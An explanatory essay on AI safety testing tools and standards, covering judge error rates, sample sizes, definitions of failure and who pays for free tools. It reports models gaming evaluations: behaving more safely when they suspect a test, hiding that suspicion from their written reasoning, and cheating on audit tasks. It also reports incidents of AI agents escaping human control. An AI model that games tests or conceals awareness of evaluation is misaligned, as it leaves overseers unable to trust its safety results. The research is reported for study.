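On the complement view, tools and standards do different jobs, and each is weak without the other. If the law requires an AI system to be "appropriately" secure and nobody has a way to test for that, two inspectors can look at the same system and disagree. Test results also have to be judged against a requirement. The shop could not tell from its 3% failure rate alone whether the assistant was good enough to launch. So a government that wants safe AI needs tools, and a company with excellent tools still needs somebody to set the pass mark.

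The most detailed support for this view comes from *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which presents the results of a meeting called the Columbia Convening. Columbia University and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, held the meeting in San Francisco on November 19, 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part in it or in the six weeks of preparation. The paper has contributors from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face as well as from universities and advocacy groups, so neither the companies nor their critics wrote it alone.

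François and colleagues strongly favour open tools. They argue that openness lets outsiders check a developer's claims, lets people fix problems without waiting for the original maker, and allows tools to reflect different cultures' ideas of harm. They also think that calling a system safe means little until somebody says what it is for. A level of error that a school could tolerate might be unacceptable in a hospital, so each sector needs its own threshold of acceptable risk. This strengthens the second premise, because the maker of a general-purpose tool usually doesn't know where people will use it. NVIDIA, for example, cannot build a single pass mark into garak that is right for both a shop and a hospital.

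They draw a comparison with car standards, which may protect only the driver or also cover small children, disabled passengers and pedestrians. Buyers may like a larger car that is more dangerous to everyone else on the road. Engineers can measure the force on a dummy in the driver's seat very precisely, but they cannot determine by measurement whether the standard should protect pedestrians. In AI, the pedestrian's equivalent might be a patient whose doctor uses transcription software. The patient never uses the software, but details it invents can end up in her medical record.

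Standards would also make the tools more useful. According to the convening's paper, developers who build on open models face a growing number of safety tools that overlap and often don't work together, which makes them slower and more expensive to use. Agreed formats could reduce both the time and the cost. Easier tools, in turn, make it cheaper to comply with a rule. François and colleagues recommend both regulation and easier tools. Regulation can enforce standards and spread good practice through an industry, while lower technical barriers are "another powerful lever". Where regulation is missing or unsettled, they say, developers often take safety measures largely because they fear for their reputation.

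The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a similar division of labour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) covers the release of powerful open-weight models, which nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can often remove with a little further training. Under the proposal, developers and their funders would build the systems. AI safety institutes, independent experts and international bodies would assess them, define the risks and set safety thresholds. Governments would regulate use and turn the thresholds into policy. How openly a company could release a model would depend on what it had shown about the model's safety.

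Özcan and colleagues want to prevent one company from publishing a model after hardly any evaluation when another has decided that a similar model is too dangerous to publish. Free tools would not prevent this. Both companies could run the same version of Petri on their models, get the same scores and still make opposite decisions, because they have no common threshold. Some companies have set their own thresholds, but these don't bind other companies, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept to its own. When Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its safety framework, which had not promised one.

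Some new software is built on the same assumption, that written requirements and technical controls belong together. Red Hat's asago links each requirement, such as those in the EU's AI Act or in NIST documents, to what an AI agent may do while it is running. An auditor can follow a single record from a policy clause to the control that implements it. Microsoft's Assert turns a requirement in ordinary English into a test that a computer can run. Both tools are useful only to someone who already has a requirement, and their makers leave the user to find a good one.

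The Linux Foundation's position is somewhere between the substitute and complement views. It joined the Open Secure AI Alliance and asks policymakers to avoid sweeping restrictions on open models. But its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) concedes that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and also calls for testing, clear governance and human oversight. The foundation wants shared tools and open standards to develop together in a neutral organisation where competitors can cooperate. Technical communities would write most of these standards for themselves, with governments as possible contributors rather than authors.

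The complement view is most vulnerable in its dependence on a competent body to set the thresholds. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the centre at NIST, which has a small budget and has had three names and several recent directors. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, suggests a way around this problem. He argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standard-setting and auditing, which a regulator under White House control could not provide. An independent board would be less exposed to a change of president, but it would still need money and technical staff, and many of the people with the right skills work for the companies.

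Others want NIST to take on a more modest task. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) examines how developers of safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing models) view the use and upkeep of their work. It criticises the secrecy of industry's safety evaluations and suggests that NIST is well placed to collect and share feedback on which benchmarks are useful in practice. It also notes that the field has no agreed rules for when to update or retire a benchmark. Such rules could help with Ball's objection about speed. A standards body might take years to agree on the conditions for retiring a test, but it would not have to meet again to retire each one.

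### Tools as a threat to standards

François and colleagues make an admission that troubles the neat division of labour. The existing lists of AI risks, they write, probably give too much weight to the perspectives of the people who develop AI systems. If a standards committee starts from such a list, the companies will have influenced the standard before the committee's first meeting. People who regard company tools as a threat build their argument on this kind of influence:

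1. Every safety test contains decisions about which harms to look for and what counts as a failure.
2. Where no formal standard exists, the company behind a popular test makes those decisions for everybody who relies on it.
3. The company often sells AI systems too, so it has a reason to leave out harms that would be expensive to fix.
4. Free and popular tools make it easier to persuade lawmakers that rules are unnecessary.
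5. Reliance on the tools therefore leaves companies in charge of the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants and tests it with a scanner that looks for data leaks, jailbreaks and abusive language. The system could pass every test and still rank older applicants lower. The employer would have a clean report to show, and an applicant who suspected discrimination would find it harder to have the complaint taken seriously. This could happen without anyone lying, simply because the scanner was designed to find other problems.

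In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) examine the military use of AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In established safety engineering, society decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over society's decision and replaced established methods and terms with vaguer ones, which they call "safety revisionism". They make the same charge against organisations devoted to AI safety. Anthropic's decision to hand Petri to a nonprofit would therefore not answer their objection, since the nonprofit is no more accountable to voters than Anthropic is. Khlaaf's contribution to the Columbia Convening's paper suggests that a person can welcome open tools and still object to their makers deciding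 what level of risk is acceptable.

Research on open-source AI gives a motive for the behaviour in the third premise. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects arguments that large technology firms use open source to shape industry standards and other developers' habits. A leaked memo from inside Google, for example, recommended that the company "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of power that this can give a few companies, including the power to decide which problems the field works on and to build their own values into how others develop and manage models. A shop that installs Llama Guard and keeps the default settings, for instance, adopts Meta's list of hazards.

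These works are mostly about AI models and general development software. They show that companies have something to gain, but not that the maker of a safety tool has left out a harm for commercial reasons. Anthropic's publication of Bloom results showing bias in Claude Opus 4.5 is some evidence to the contrary, since a company intent on flattering its products could have withheld the results.

For the fourth premise, critics can point to what companies have asked of lawmakers. The July letter cites red teaming and evaluation by a wide community as grounds for leaving open models largely unrestricted. The software developer Simon Willison describes the letter as "shepherded by Microsoft" and counts 235 companies among its signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads it as a clear attempt to head off a ban or limits on open-weight models, though he finds the concern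 reasonable. NVIDIA's statement likewise combines models and security tools in one request. Few people want to restrict garak, and the disagreement is over powerful models that anyone can download, so combining the two lets the popularity of the tools help the case for the models.

The charge also appears in academic work on regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to regulators, cites a 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, whose subtitle is about how companies and others use "AI safety" against oversight. Still, using safety work to oppose one rule is different from using it to oppose all of them. The July letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms. Critics may reasonably reply that such protections would come too late for the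 first victims.

The clearest statement of the political demand that goes with the threat view is a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer (ARI 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, signed it with 19 other organisations and five individuals. The signatories ask that any federal framework "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding and enforceable safety standards. They also want mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, and include groups that worry mainly about human extinction.

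Their reasons are mostly about the companies' conduct. They cite a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human control, accounts from whistleblowers, and products that endangered users. They write that companies have not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The letter does not mention free testing tools, and nothing in it would prevent a regulator from using them. A law that set a public pass mark and let an independent auditor run PyRIT could satisfy the signatories. They are therefore close to the complement view on what should happen next, but differ in how far they trust the companies in the meantime. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly wants to make sure that AI companies consider the public interest in their decisions.

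David Robinson, who until recently was a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the voluntary safety accord AI companies signed at the White House in September was "no substitute for hard law". One reason he gave was that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". Ball uses almost the same fact to argue that government cannot keep up. Robinson takes it to mean that companies have too little time to be careful unless something compels them. Speed alone doesn't favour either side, because it makes public rules go out of date faster and private mistakes spread faster.

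The best reply to the threat view is that companies can influence governments too. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to dominate the agency that oversees it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". It adds that the danger is greater where technology moves fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. Having a public agency write a test instead of NVIDIA may therefore change less than the coalition hopes. But a public agency usually has to publish its proposals, take comments and answer to elected officials, while a company can change its scoring method without having to explain why.

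### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress, but much of it is about five questions of fact.

- **What does a test result show about safety?** The substitute view needs a low failure rate in testing to mean few failures in use. The complement view needs results that are stable enough to compare with a threshold.
- **Are released tools public goods?** If companies can profitably keep supplying and maintaining tools that everybody can use, governments have less reason to pay for their own. If the best parts end up behind a price, a standard that relies on them would favour those who can afford it.
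- **Who controls a tool after its release?** An open licence lets anyone change the code. The threat view loses much of its force if outsiders really do influence what the main version tests for, and keeps it if the original company still decides.
- **How do tools connect with formal standards?** Partnership requires standards that are specific enough to test and tools that measure what the standards require. It also matters whether tools inform the standards or take their place while the committees are still working.
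- **Does voluntary use last without enforcement?** Sacks expects liability and the market to keep companies careful. The coalition expects companies to drop their commitments when these become expensive.

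## What a test result shows about safety

If the online shop fixes its courier problem, runs all 1,000 test conversations again and gets a clean report, it might want to show a regulator that report as proof that the assistant protects customers' data. Toymakers can use a result from the choking cylinder this way, because a toy that sticks out of the cylinder in every position is too big to fit inside. The shop's report is weaker evidence, because the judge may have missed failures and the sample may have been too small to contain any. Customers may also do things the testers never tried, and the regulator may disagree with the shop about what counts as a failure.

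### Errors by the judge

Even a seemingly accurate judge can badly distort a failure rate. If 50 of 1,000 responses are failures, the true rate is 5%. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of good responses would flag 45 of the 50 failures and 38 of the 950 good responses. The reported rate would be 8.3%, but only 45 of the 83 flagged responses would be real failures. The false alarms have such a large effect because good responses outnumber failures by 19 to 1.

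The general formula is:

reported rate = c × t + w × (1 − t)

Here t is the true failure rate, c is the share of failures the judge catches, and w is the share of good responses it wrongly flags. In the example, the reported failure rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.083. If the assistant never failed, the same judge would still flag 4% of its responses, so a regulator who required a reported failure rate of at most 3% would reject it.

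Using the same judge for every system can still produce misleading comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that both fail half the time. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other because it raises more false alarms about the first and misses more failures in the second. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, also describe a real case in which two judges often labelled a typical safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

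A tester who knows how often the judge errs can turn the formula around:

t = (reported rate − w) / (c − w)

This gives (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.9 − 0.04) = 0.05, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening. To estimate c and w, people label a sample of responses and compare their labels with the judge's. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled responses narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points. A shop with a failure rate of around 3% would need a much narrower range.

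The correction also works badly when the judge flags good responses almost as often as bad ones. In that case, c − w is close to zero, and dividing by it turns small errors in the labelled sample into large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figures can then put two models in the wrong order.

The measured accuracy of real judges varies a lot between studies. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, run against four models. The researchers, from Fujitsu, labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, for garak. PyRIT, whose judges were language models, made the fewest errors. One fixed rule in the study treated the word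 "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even when the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. All four tools have changed since then.

In *When Scanners Lie*, another Fujitsu team (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test of garak. They used version 0.13.2 to attack three models in 25 categories and collected about 23,000 responses. They judged each response twice, once with garak's default detectors, which are mostly fixed rules, and once with the language model Grok-4.1. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

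Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, to judge which was right in those 22 categories. The default detectors agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. In garak's "misleading" category, the default detectors agreed with it only 2% of the time, though they did better than Grok in four other categories. Using Grok throughout added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. The disagreement between the default detectors and Grok is a solid finding, but the accuracy figures are less certain because they assume that GPT-5.2 was right. One of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-5.2's verdicts and agreed with 93% of them.

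*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels for 6,642 responses to adversarial prompts, and finds that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the result describes hard cases rather than a typical scan. The judges were also almost unanimously wrong about some behaviours. Petri 2.0's use of judges from three companies may therefore reduce favouritism without removing mistakes that all three make.

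### What a clean result rules out

Even with a perfect judge, a test covers only a sample of a system's behavior. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% convention, 300 clean attempts therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but nothing lower. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean attempts. A failure rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests.

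Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to eight popular test sets. A model that passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. For the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, the figure is about one in 700. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 prompts without a failure. To compare two models, a tester would need even more, about 3,700 prompts for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%.

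These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but the shop's 1,000 responses come from only 20 probes. If one version of the courier story works, other versions probably will too. A common correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of responses in each group, which is 50 per probe for the shop, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is just 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, and the 1,000 responses count as about 170 independent ones. A clean report would then rule out failure rates above roughly 1.8%, rather than 0.3%.

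The arithmetic also holds only if later requests resemble the test prompts. But somebody who wants a stranger's address tries different prompts until one works, then uses it again and perhaps shares it. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A low failure rate per attempt may therefore give little protection against somebody who keeps trying.

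Test prompts don't look much like ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference is partly deliberate, since most users are not attackers. It is harder to check whether the test prompts resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A clean result on one kind of request puts no limit on the failure rate for another unless there is some reason to think the two kinds are alike.

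A small test can help forecast how often failures will occur across many more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a failure, even if it has not produced one yet, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. Its forecasts of misuse risk across 90,000 queries, based on 900, were usually accurate to within a factor of ten. The method still assumes that the later queries are of the same kind as the earlier ones.

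Skilled testers can also learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur imagines a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by this team is as much evidence that a system is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test set. If a team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure to break a system is no evidence of safety. To tell the two teams apart, a company would have to try them on systems it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable, and according to Kaur, laboratories almost never publish the results of such trials.

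### Tests unlike real use

Language is a simple example of a gap in coverage. When Brokman and colleagues compared the four scanners in 2024, neither garak nor CyberSecEval could look for weaknesses in languages other than English. garak can now translate its prompts, but its judges must also be able to assess replies in other languages. A rule that searches for English phrases such as "I cannot help" will not recognise a refusal in Turkish.

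Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the harm may come from what they do rather than what they write. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then asking security experts whether the result is dangerous. All three authors work at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing.

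An attack by an agent may also take many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) concludes that what a clean test result reveals about the risk of a whole campaign depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. An intruder who has to start again after every mistake is less dangerous than one who can retry the last step without losing progress, even if both have the same chance of success at each step. Guardrails do not make up for these limits of testing, because determined users can sometimes evade them.

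Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which a toy in the cylinder does not have. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy institute, describes the main worry, which is that a model may appear more honest or cooperative in a test than it will be later if it infers that it has to look safe before its developer will release it.

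The evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks both as single chat messages and as control of a robot in a simulation. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they seemed to suspect a test in 19% of the chat episodes and 6% of the robot episodes. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. That looks like better behaviour under observation, although the tasks that aroused suspicion may also have been easier to recognise as dangerous. Suspicion also did not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model worked out that it was in a simulation and considered that the right answer might be to refuse, but it went ahead with the pour after reasoning that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

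*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures both how well models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise. A regulator could use the second measurement to give less weight to tests that models easily spot.

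Researchers often check whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, but the suspicion may not appear there. OpenAI warns that thoughts about tests and oversight may not stay visible in this reasoning with further training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes research on the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos model. The research found that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in its reasoning. The drop in awareness that Anthropic reported for Petri 2.0 could therefore be partly because models still suspected a test but no longer wrote it down.

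One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic tried this by giving Petri's auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Audit transcripts then looked more realistic than transcripts of real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the target models cheated on their tasks about as often as before. The cruder audits may already have measured cheating fairly well, or the more realistic ones may still not have been convincing enough to change the models' behavior.

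The measure is also unreliable. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that the same transcript can win or lose depending on whether it comes first or second in the pair. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that more natural wording does little to make audits more realistic. The harmful scenarios and the unnatural shape of the conversations still reveal that the model is being tested. This may be hard to fix, because a safety test usually has to give the model an opportunity to do harm, and most real conversations don't.

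### What counts as a failure

Two testers can read the same responses, make no mistakes and still report different failure rates. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 responses reveal another customer's order code and 25 more reveal only what another customer bought, a tester who counts only codes will report 2%, while one who counts any disclosure will report 4.5%.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters by applying eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under one kind of attack. The reported failure rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers labelled the responses by hand and found failure rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too small a difference to mean much. Yet one judge, the HarmBench classifier, made Llama 2 look worse,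 at 4.4% against 1.9%, while another, OpenAI's moderation filter, made Llama 3 look worse, at 7.7% against 3.5%.

Some of the disagreement came from errors. OpenAI's filter, which received only the response and not the request, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions. The filter has no category for misinformation, so it missed many pieces of fake news. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear, two judges flagged the story as violent and two others treated it as parody. The failure rate also depended on the cut-off. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and its rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as failures, but 1.3% if only 5s did. Because there was only one human labeller and the two models tested were old, the exact rates are less important than how widely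 they varied.

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took their definition from an earlier paper or left it to the judge. This supports one premise of the threat view, that whoever builds a popular test decides what counts as harm for its users. Even researchers, who have more time than a shop to define harm, often accept the tool's definition.

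The failure rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The testers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the first method, but had used a single response for the second. Some of the requests in such studies are harmless. One set of supposedly forbidden prompts included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of its ten prompts about political activities, the researchers thought only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

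Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. In their own test, a response counted as a violation only if it was designed for attack and specific enough to act on. They sent 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks to six models. The worst, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, and the best two did so on fewer than 1%. A modest change to the definition probably wouldn't close that gap.

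A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on that measure, but it would be useless to the people who defend networks. Oathout and colleagues therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They also grade the severity of failures by what the user asked for, a difference that a single failure rate would hide. Supplying a working scanner for security holes is a medium problem when the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one when the user named a target.

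### Safety and general ability

Some safety tests may mostly measure how capable a model is. SafetyBench, the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined, consists of multiple-choice questions. A model can do better on them by knowing more and reading more carefully, without becoming any less willing to help a criminal. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. They warned that developers could present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

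Safety sometimes depends on ability, so a safety test that also measures ability isn't always flawed. A health chatbot, for example, needs medical knowledge to give the right dose of paracetamol. But greater ability can also make a system less safe, as when an attack using encoded instructions worked on ChatGPT but not on an older model that couldn't read them. Tests that reward ability get easier with each generation of models. If a standard kept the same pass mark, nearly every new model would eventually pass, including models that had become more dangerous in other ways.

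### What imperfect tests can still do

Defenders of the tools can accept most of these criticisms. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", an example showing that a system can fail in a certain way. One confirmed leak showed the shop's engineers that the assistant could reveal other people's orders, and that was reason enough to restrict the database even without an accurate failure rate.

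Clean results have some value too. Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks and shows that they work well for common failures. If an unsafe system would fail 1% of the time and an acceptable one half as often, the acceptable system is about 14 times as likely to pass 520 prompts without a failure. Even a single failure would point towards the acceptable system, because the unsafe one would fail about five times on average. But if the unsafe system would fail only once in 10,000 prompts, a clean run is hardly evidence at all, because that system would usually produce one too. Test sets of today's size are therefore much better suited to detecting frequent problems, such as bad advice, than rare catastrophes.

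Government testers have found company tools useful despite their limits. The UK AI Security Institute has its own testing software, but Anthropic says the institute made Petri a major part of how it assesses whether models might sabotage AI research. Tools also make a test easier to repeat. If the shop runs the same version of garak with the same probes and judge before and after a repair, many of the judge's errors will affect both results about equally, so the change in the failure rate can be more reliable than either figure alone. This no longer holds if the repair also changes the style of the assistant's replies in a way that confuses the judge.

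Comparing the tools with an ideal standard is also unfair. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI Act includes a test for leaks like the shop's, so a company could hold a management certificate and still have an assistant that gives away addresses. A customer can learn more about the assistant from a well-documented failure rate of 3% than from the certificate, even if the true rate might be 1% or 5%.

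But a result good enough for engineers may not be good enough to decide whether a product can be sold. The shop can investigate a false alarm in an afternoon, whereas a company that fails an official test because of one could lose months of sales. Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set a minimum accuracy for the judges in scanning tools. If a scanner's judge fell below the minimum for one kind of weakness, the scanner would not qualify to test for it, however many relevant probes it had. NVIDIA could improve garak until it qualified, but someone else would have to set the minimum and check the judge against human labels.

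## Whether released tools are public goods

If a regulator set such a minimum and garak's judge for one kind of weakness fell short of it, NVIDIA would have to decide whether to pay for the repair. Banks, hospitals and rival AI companies that use garak might gain far more from the repair than NVIDIA would, but the tool is free, so their gain would bring NVIDIA no revenue. A government that wants to rely on free tools needs to know which improvements a company has reason to fund, and what else users must buy to use the tools.

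### What an open licence leaves out

The code of a tool like NVIDIA's garak is a public good in the economist's sense. One company's use doesn't leave less for others, and NVIDIA cannot take back the versions it has already published under the Apache licence. Purple Llama, the Meta project that includes Llama Guard, is a more mixed case. Its security benchmarks and insecure-code filter have MIT licences, according to SourcePulse's *PurpleLlama by meta-llama*, but its guard models have Meta's own Llama licences. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a later version of *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that Meta's licence is restrictive and explicitly revocable.

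Publishing test data can make it less useful. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published prompt may end up in a later model's training data. The model may then handle that prompt safely and still fail on similar ones. One developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* argued that a prompt is valid only until somebody shares it, and he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. Published test data is partly like what economists call a "common-pool resource", which is open to everyone but can be used up, such as fish in the sea. A developer can preserve the prompts by keeping them secret, but then outsiders can't run or check the test.

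Computing power is a private good, because two people cannot use the same hour on a processor. A simple scan needs little of it. Having Grok judge every response in Erez and colleagues' garak test added only a few dollars to the cost. Long audits cost more, because AI models write the test, answer it and grade it. If one audit costs $200 in model fees, a small company that repeats it every week will spend $10,400 a year to run a free tool.

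A paid model that serves as the judge is more like a toll road. One more user takes little from the others, but the provider can turn anyone away. The provider can also retire the model, and then nobody can repeat the test exactly. Tan and colleagues add that terms of service can hinder independent testing. For example, OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Testers can avoid these problems with an open-weight judge, but they need hardware to run it.

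Skill may be the scarcest resource needed to use these tools. Most AI development teams have no dedicated safety expertise, according to *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025). Anyone who can install garak can get a report from it, but a novice may not realise that the failures behind a reported 4% rate could all be false alarms. Tan and colleagues compare open AI models to a library whose books are free, but whose collection has grown so large that visitors have to hire a guide to find anything. They are discussing large models, which are expensive to run. Testing software is cheaper, but a bank with its own red team will still get much more out of garak than a small charity will.

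### Why companies give tools away

Companies often build these tools for themselves. Microsoft's red team wrote PyRIT to speed up its own work, and Microsoft later built RAMPART on top of it for engineers to test systems during development. RAMPART has also helped Microsoft investigate reported vulnerabilities in its own products. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of the company's AI red team told CyberScoop that RAMPART helped cut a week of manual work to hours. Such time savings can justify building a tool even if nobody outside the company uses it.

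Releasing the tool is a separate decision. In a 2003 paper on open-source software, Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh examined why developers give their work away. Economists had generally assumed that people invest in an invention when they can stop others from copying it or when somebody subsidises the work. Many open-source developers had neither reason, yet they funded the work themselves and then gave it away. Von Hippel and von Krogh called this the "private-collective" model of innovation. They argued that contributors gain things that people who only download the code do not, such as what they learn by writing it and a program that fits their own needs, and that they often lose little by giving the code away.

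Releasing a free tool can also increase demand for a large AI company's paid products. In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its commercial platform for developing AI applications (Microsoft, *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, 2025). A developer who already knows the free tool has one more reason to choose the platform. Microsoft's older testing tool, Counterfit, has a similar connection, since Azure is the only cloud service listed on Microsoft's *Counterfit* page.

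Publicity is another motive. The developer who gives his datasets expiry dates thought companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. A company can also influence what the industry regards as normal by releasing tools. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) listed making best practices easier to adopt as one of the project's aims. If other developers learn best practice from Meta's tools, Meta will probably have to change little to comply with it.

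Companies also hope for free help from outsiders, who can save them some maintenance costs by reporting bugs and submitting fixes. Meta announced that many of the more than 100 partners from its Llama 2 launch would work with it on open safety tools. But these savings may be shrinking, because AI has made it easy to produce code that looks plausible and takes a person a long time to check. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describes maintainers overwhelmed by such contributions. Some projects respond by restricting who can contribute, which also keeps out newcomers who might have become maintainers.

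### Which tools a company will pay for

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, modelled what happens when people fund a public good without coordinating. Each person takes everyone else's contribution as fixed and gives until another dollar would bring them less than a dollar's worth of benefit. Because they don't count the benefit to others, the group usually ends up with less of the good than would be best for its members.

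In an invented example, a company is considering a safety testing tool and an extension that would make the tool work in 20 more languages. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Cost | Worth to the maker | Worth to outsiders | Maker's net gain | Everyone's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Extension | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | −0.8 | 3.2 |

The company gains $1 million from the tool, so it builds it even if it does not care about the outsiders, who gain $10 million and pay nothing. It leaves out the extension because it would lose $0.8 million on it, although the combined benefit to everyone would far exceed the cost. In general, a company acting alone supplies a tool only if its own benefit exceeds the cost, so it does not build worthwhile tools that cost more than its own benefit but less than the combined benefit.

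The outsiders could pay for the extension themselves. If there are 40 of them and each would gain $100,000, they could cover the company's $800,000 loss by paying $20,000 each. But each would gain more by letting the other 39 pay, and somebody would have to organise the collection. The company could instead sell the extension for $30,000. If all 40 bought it, the company would take in $1.2 million and make a profit of $400,000. This is the reasoning behind open core, in which the basic version is free and the fuller version is sold. In practice the outsiders would value the extension differently, and a charity that would gain only $10,000 from it would not buy it.

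Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the standard model of giving, the share of people who contribute falls towards zero as the group grows. He meant this as a criticism of the model, because real charities attract many more donors than it predicts, and he concluded that people must have other motives for giving. The prediction looks more realistic for software, where a popular tool can have thousands of users and one company that pays for most of the work.

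The maker's benefit can also change. If the company moved into another business and the tool's value to it fell from $3 million to $1.5 million, it would save money by stopping work on the tool. Outsiders would still value the tool at $10 million but would have no say in the decision.

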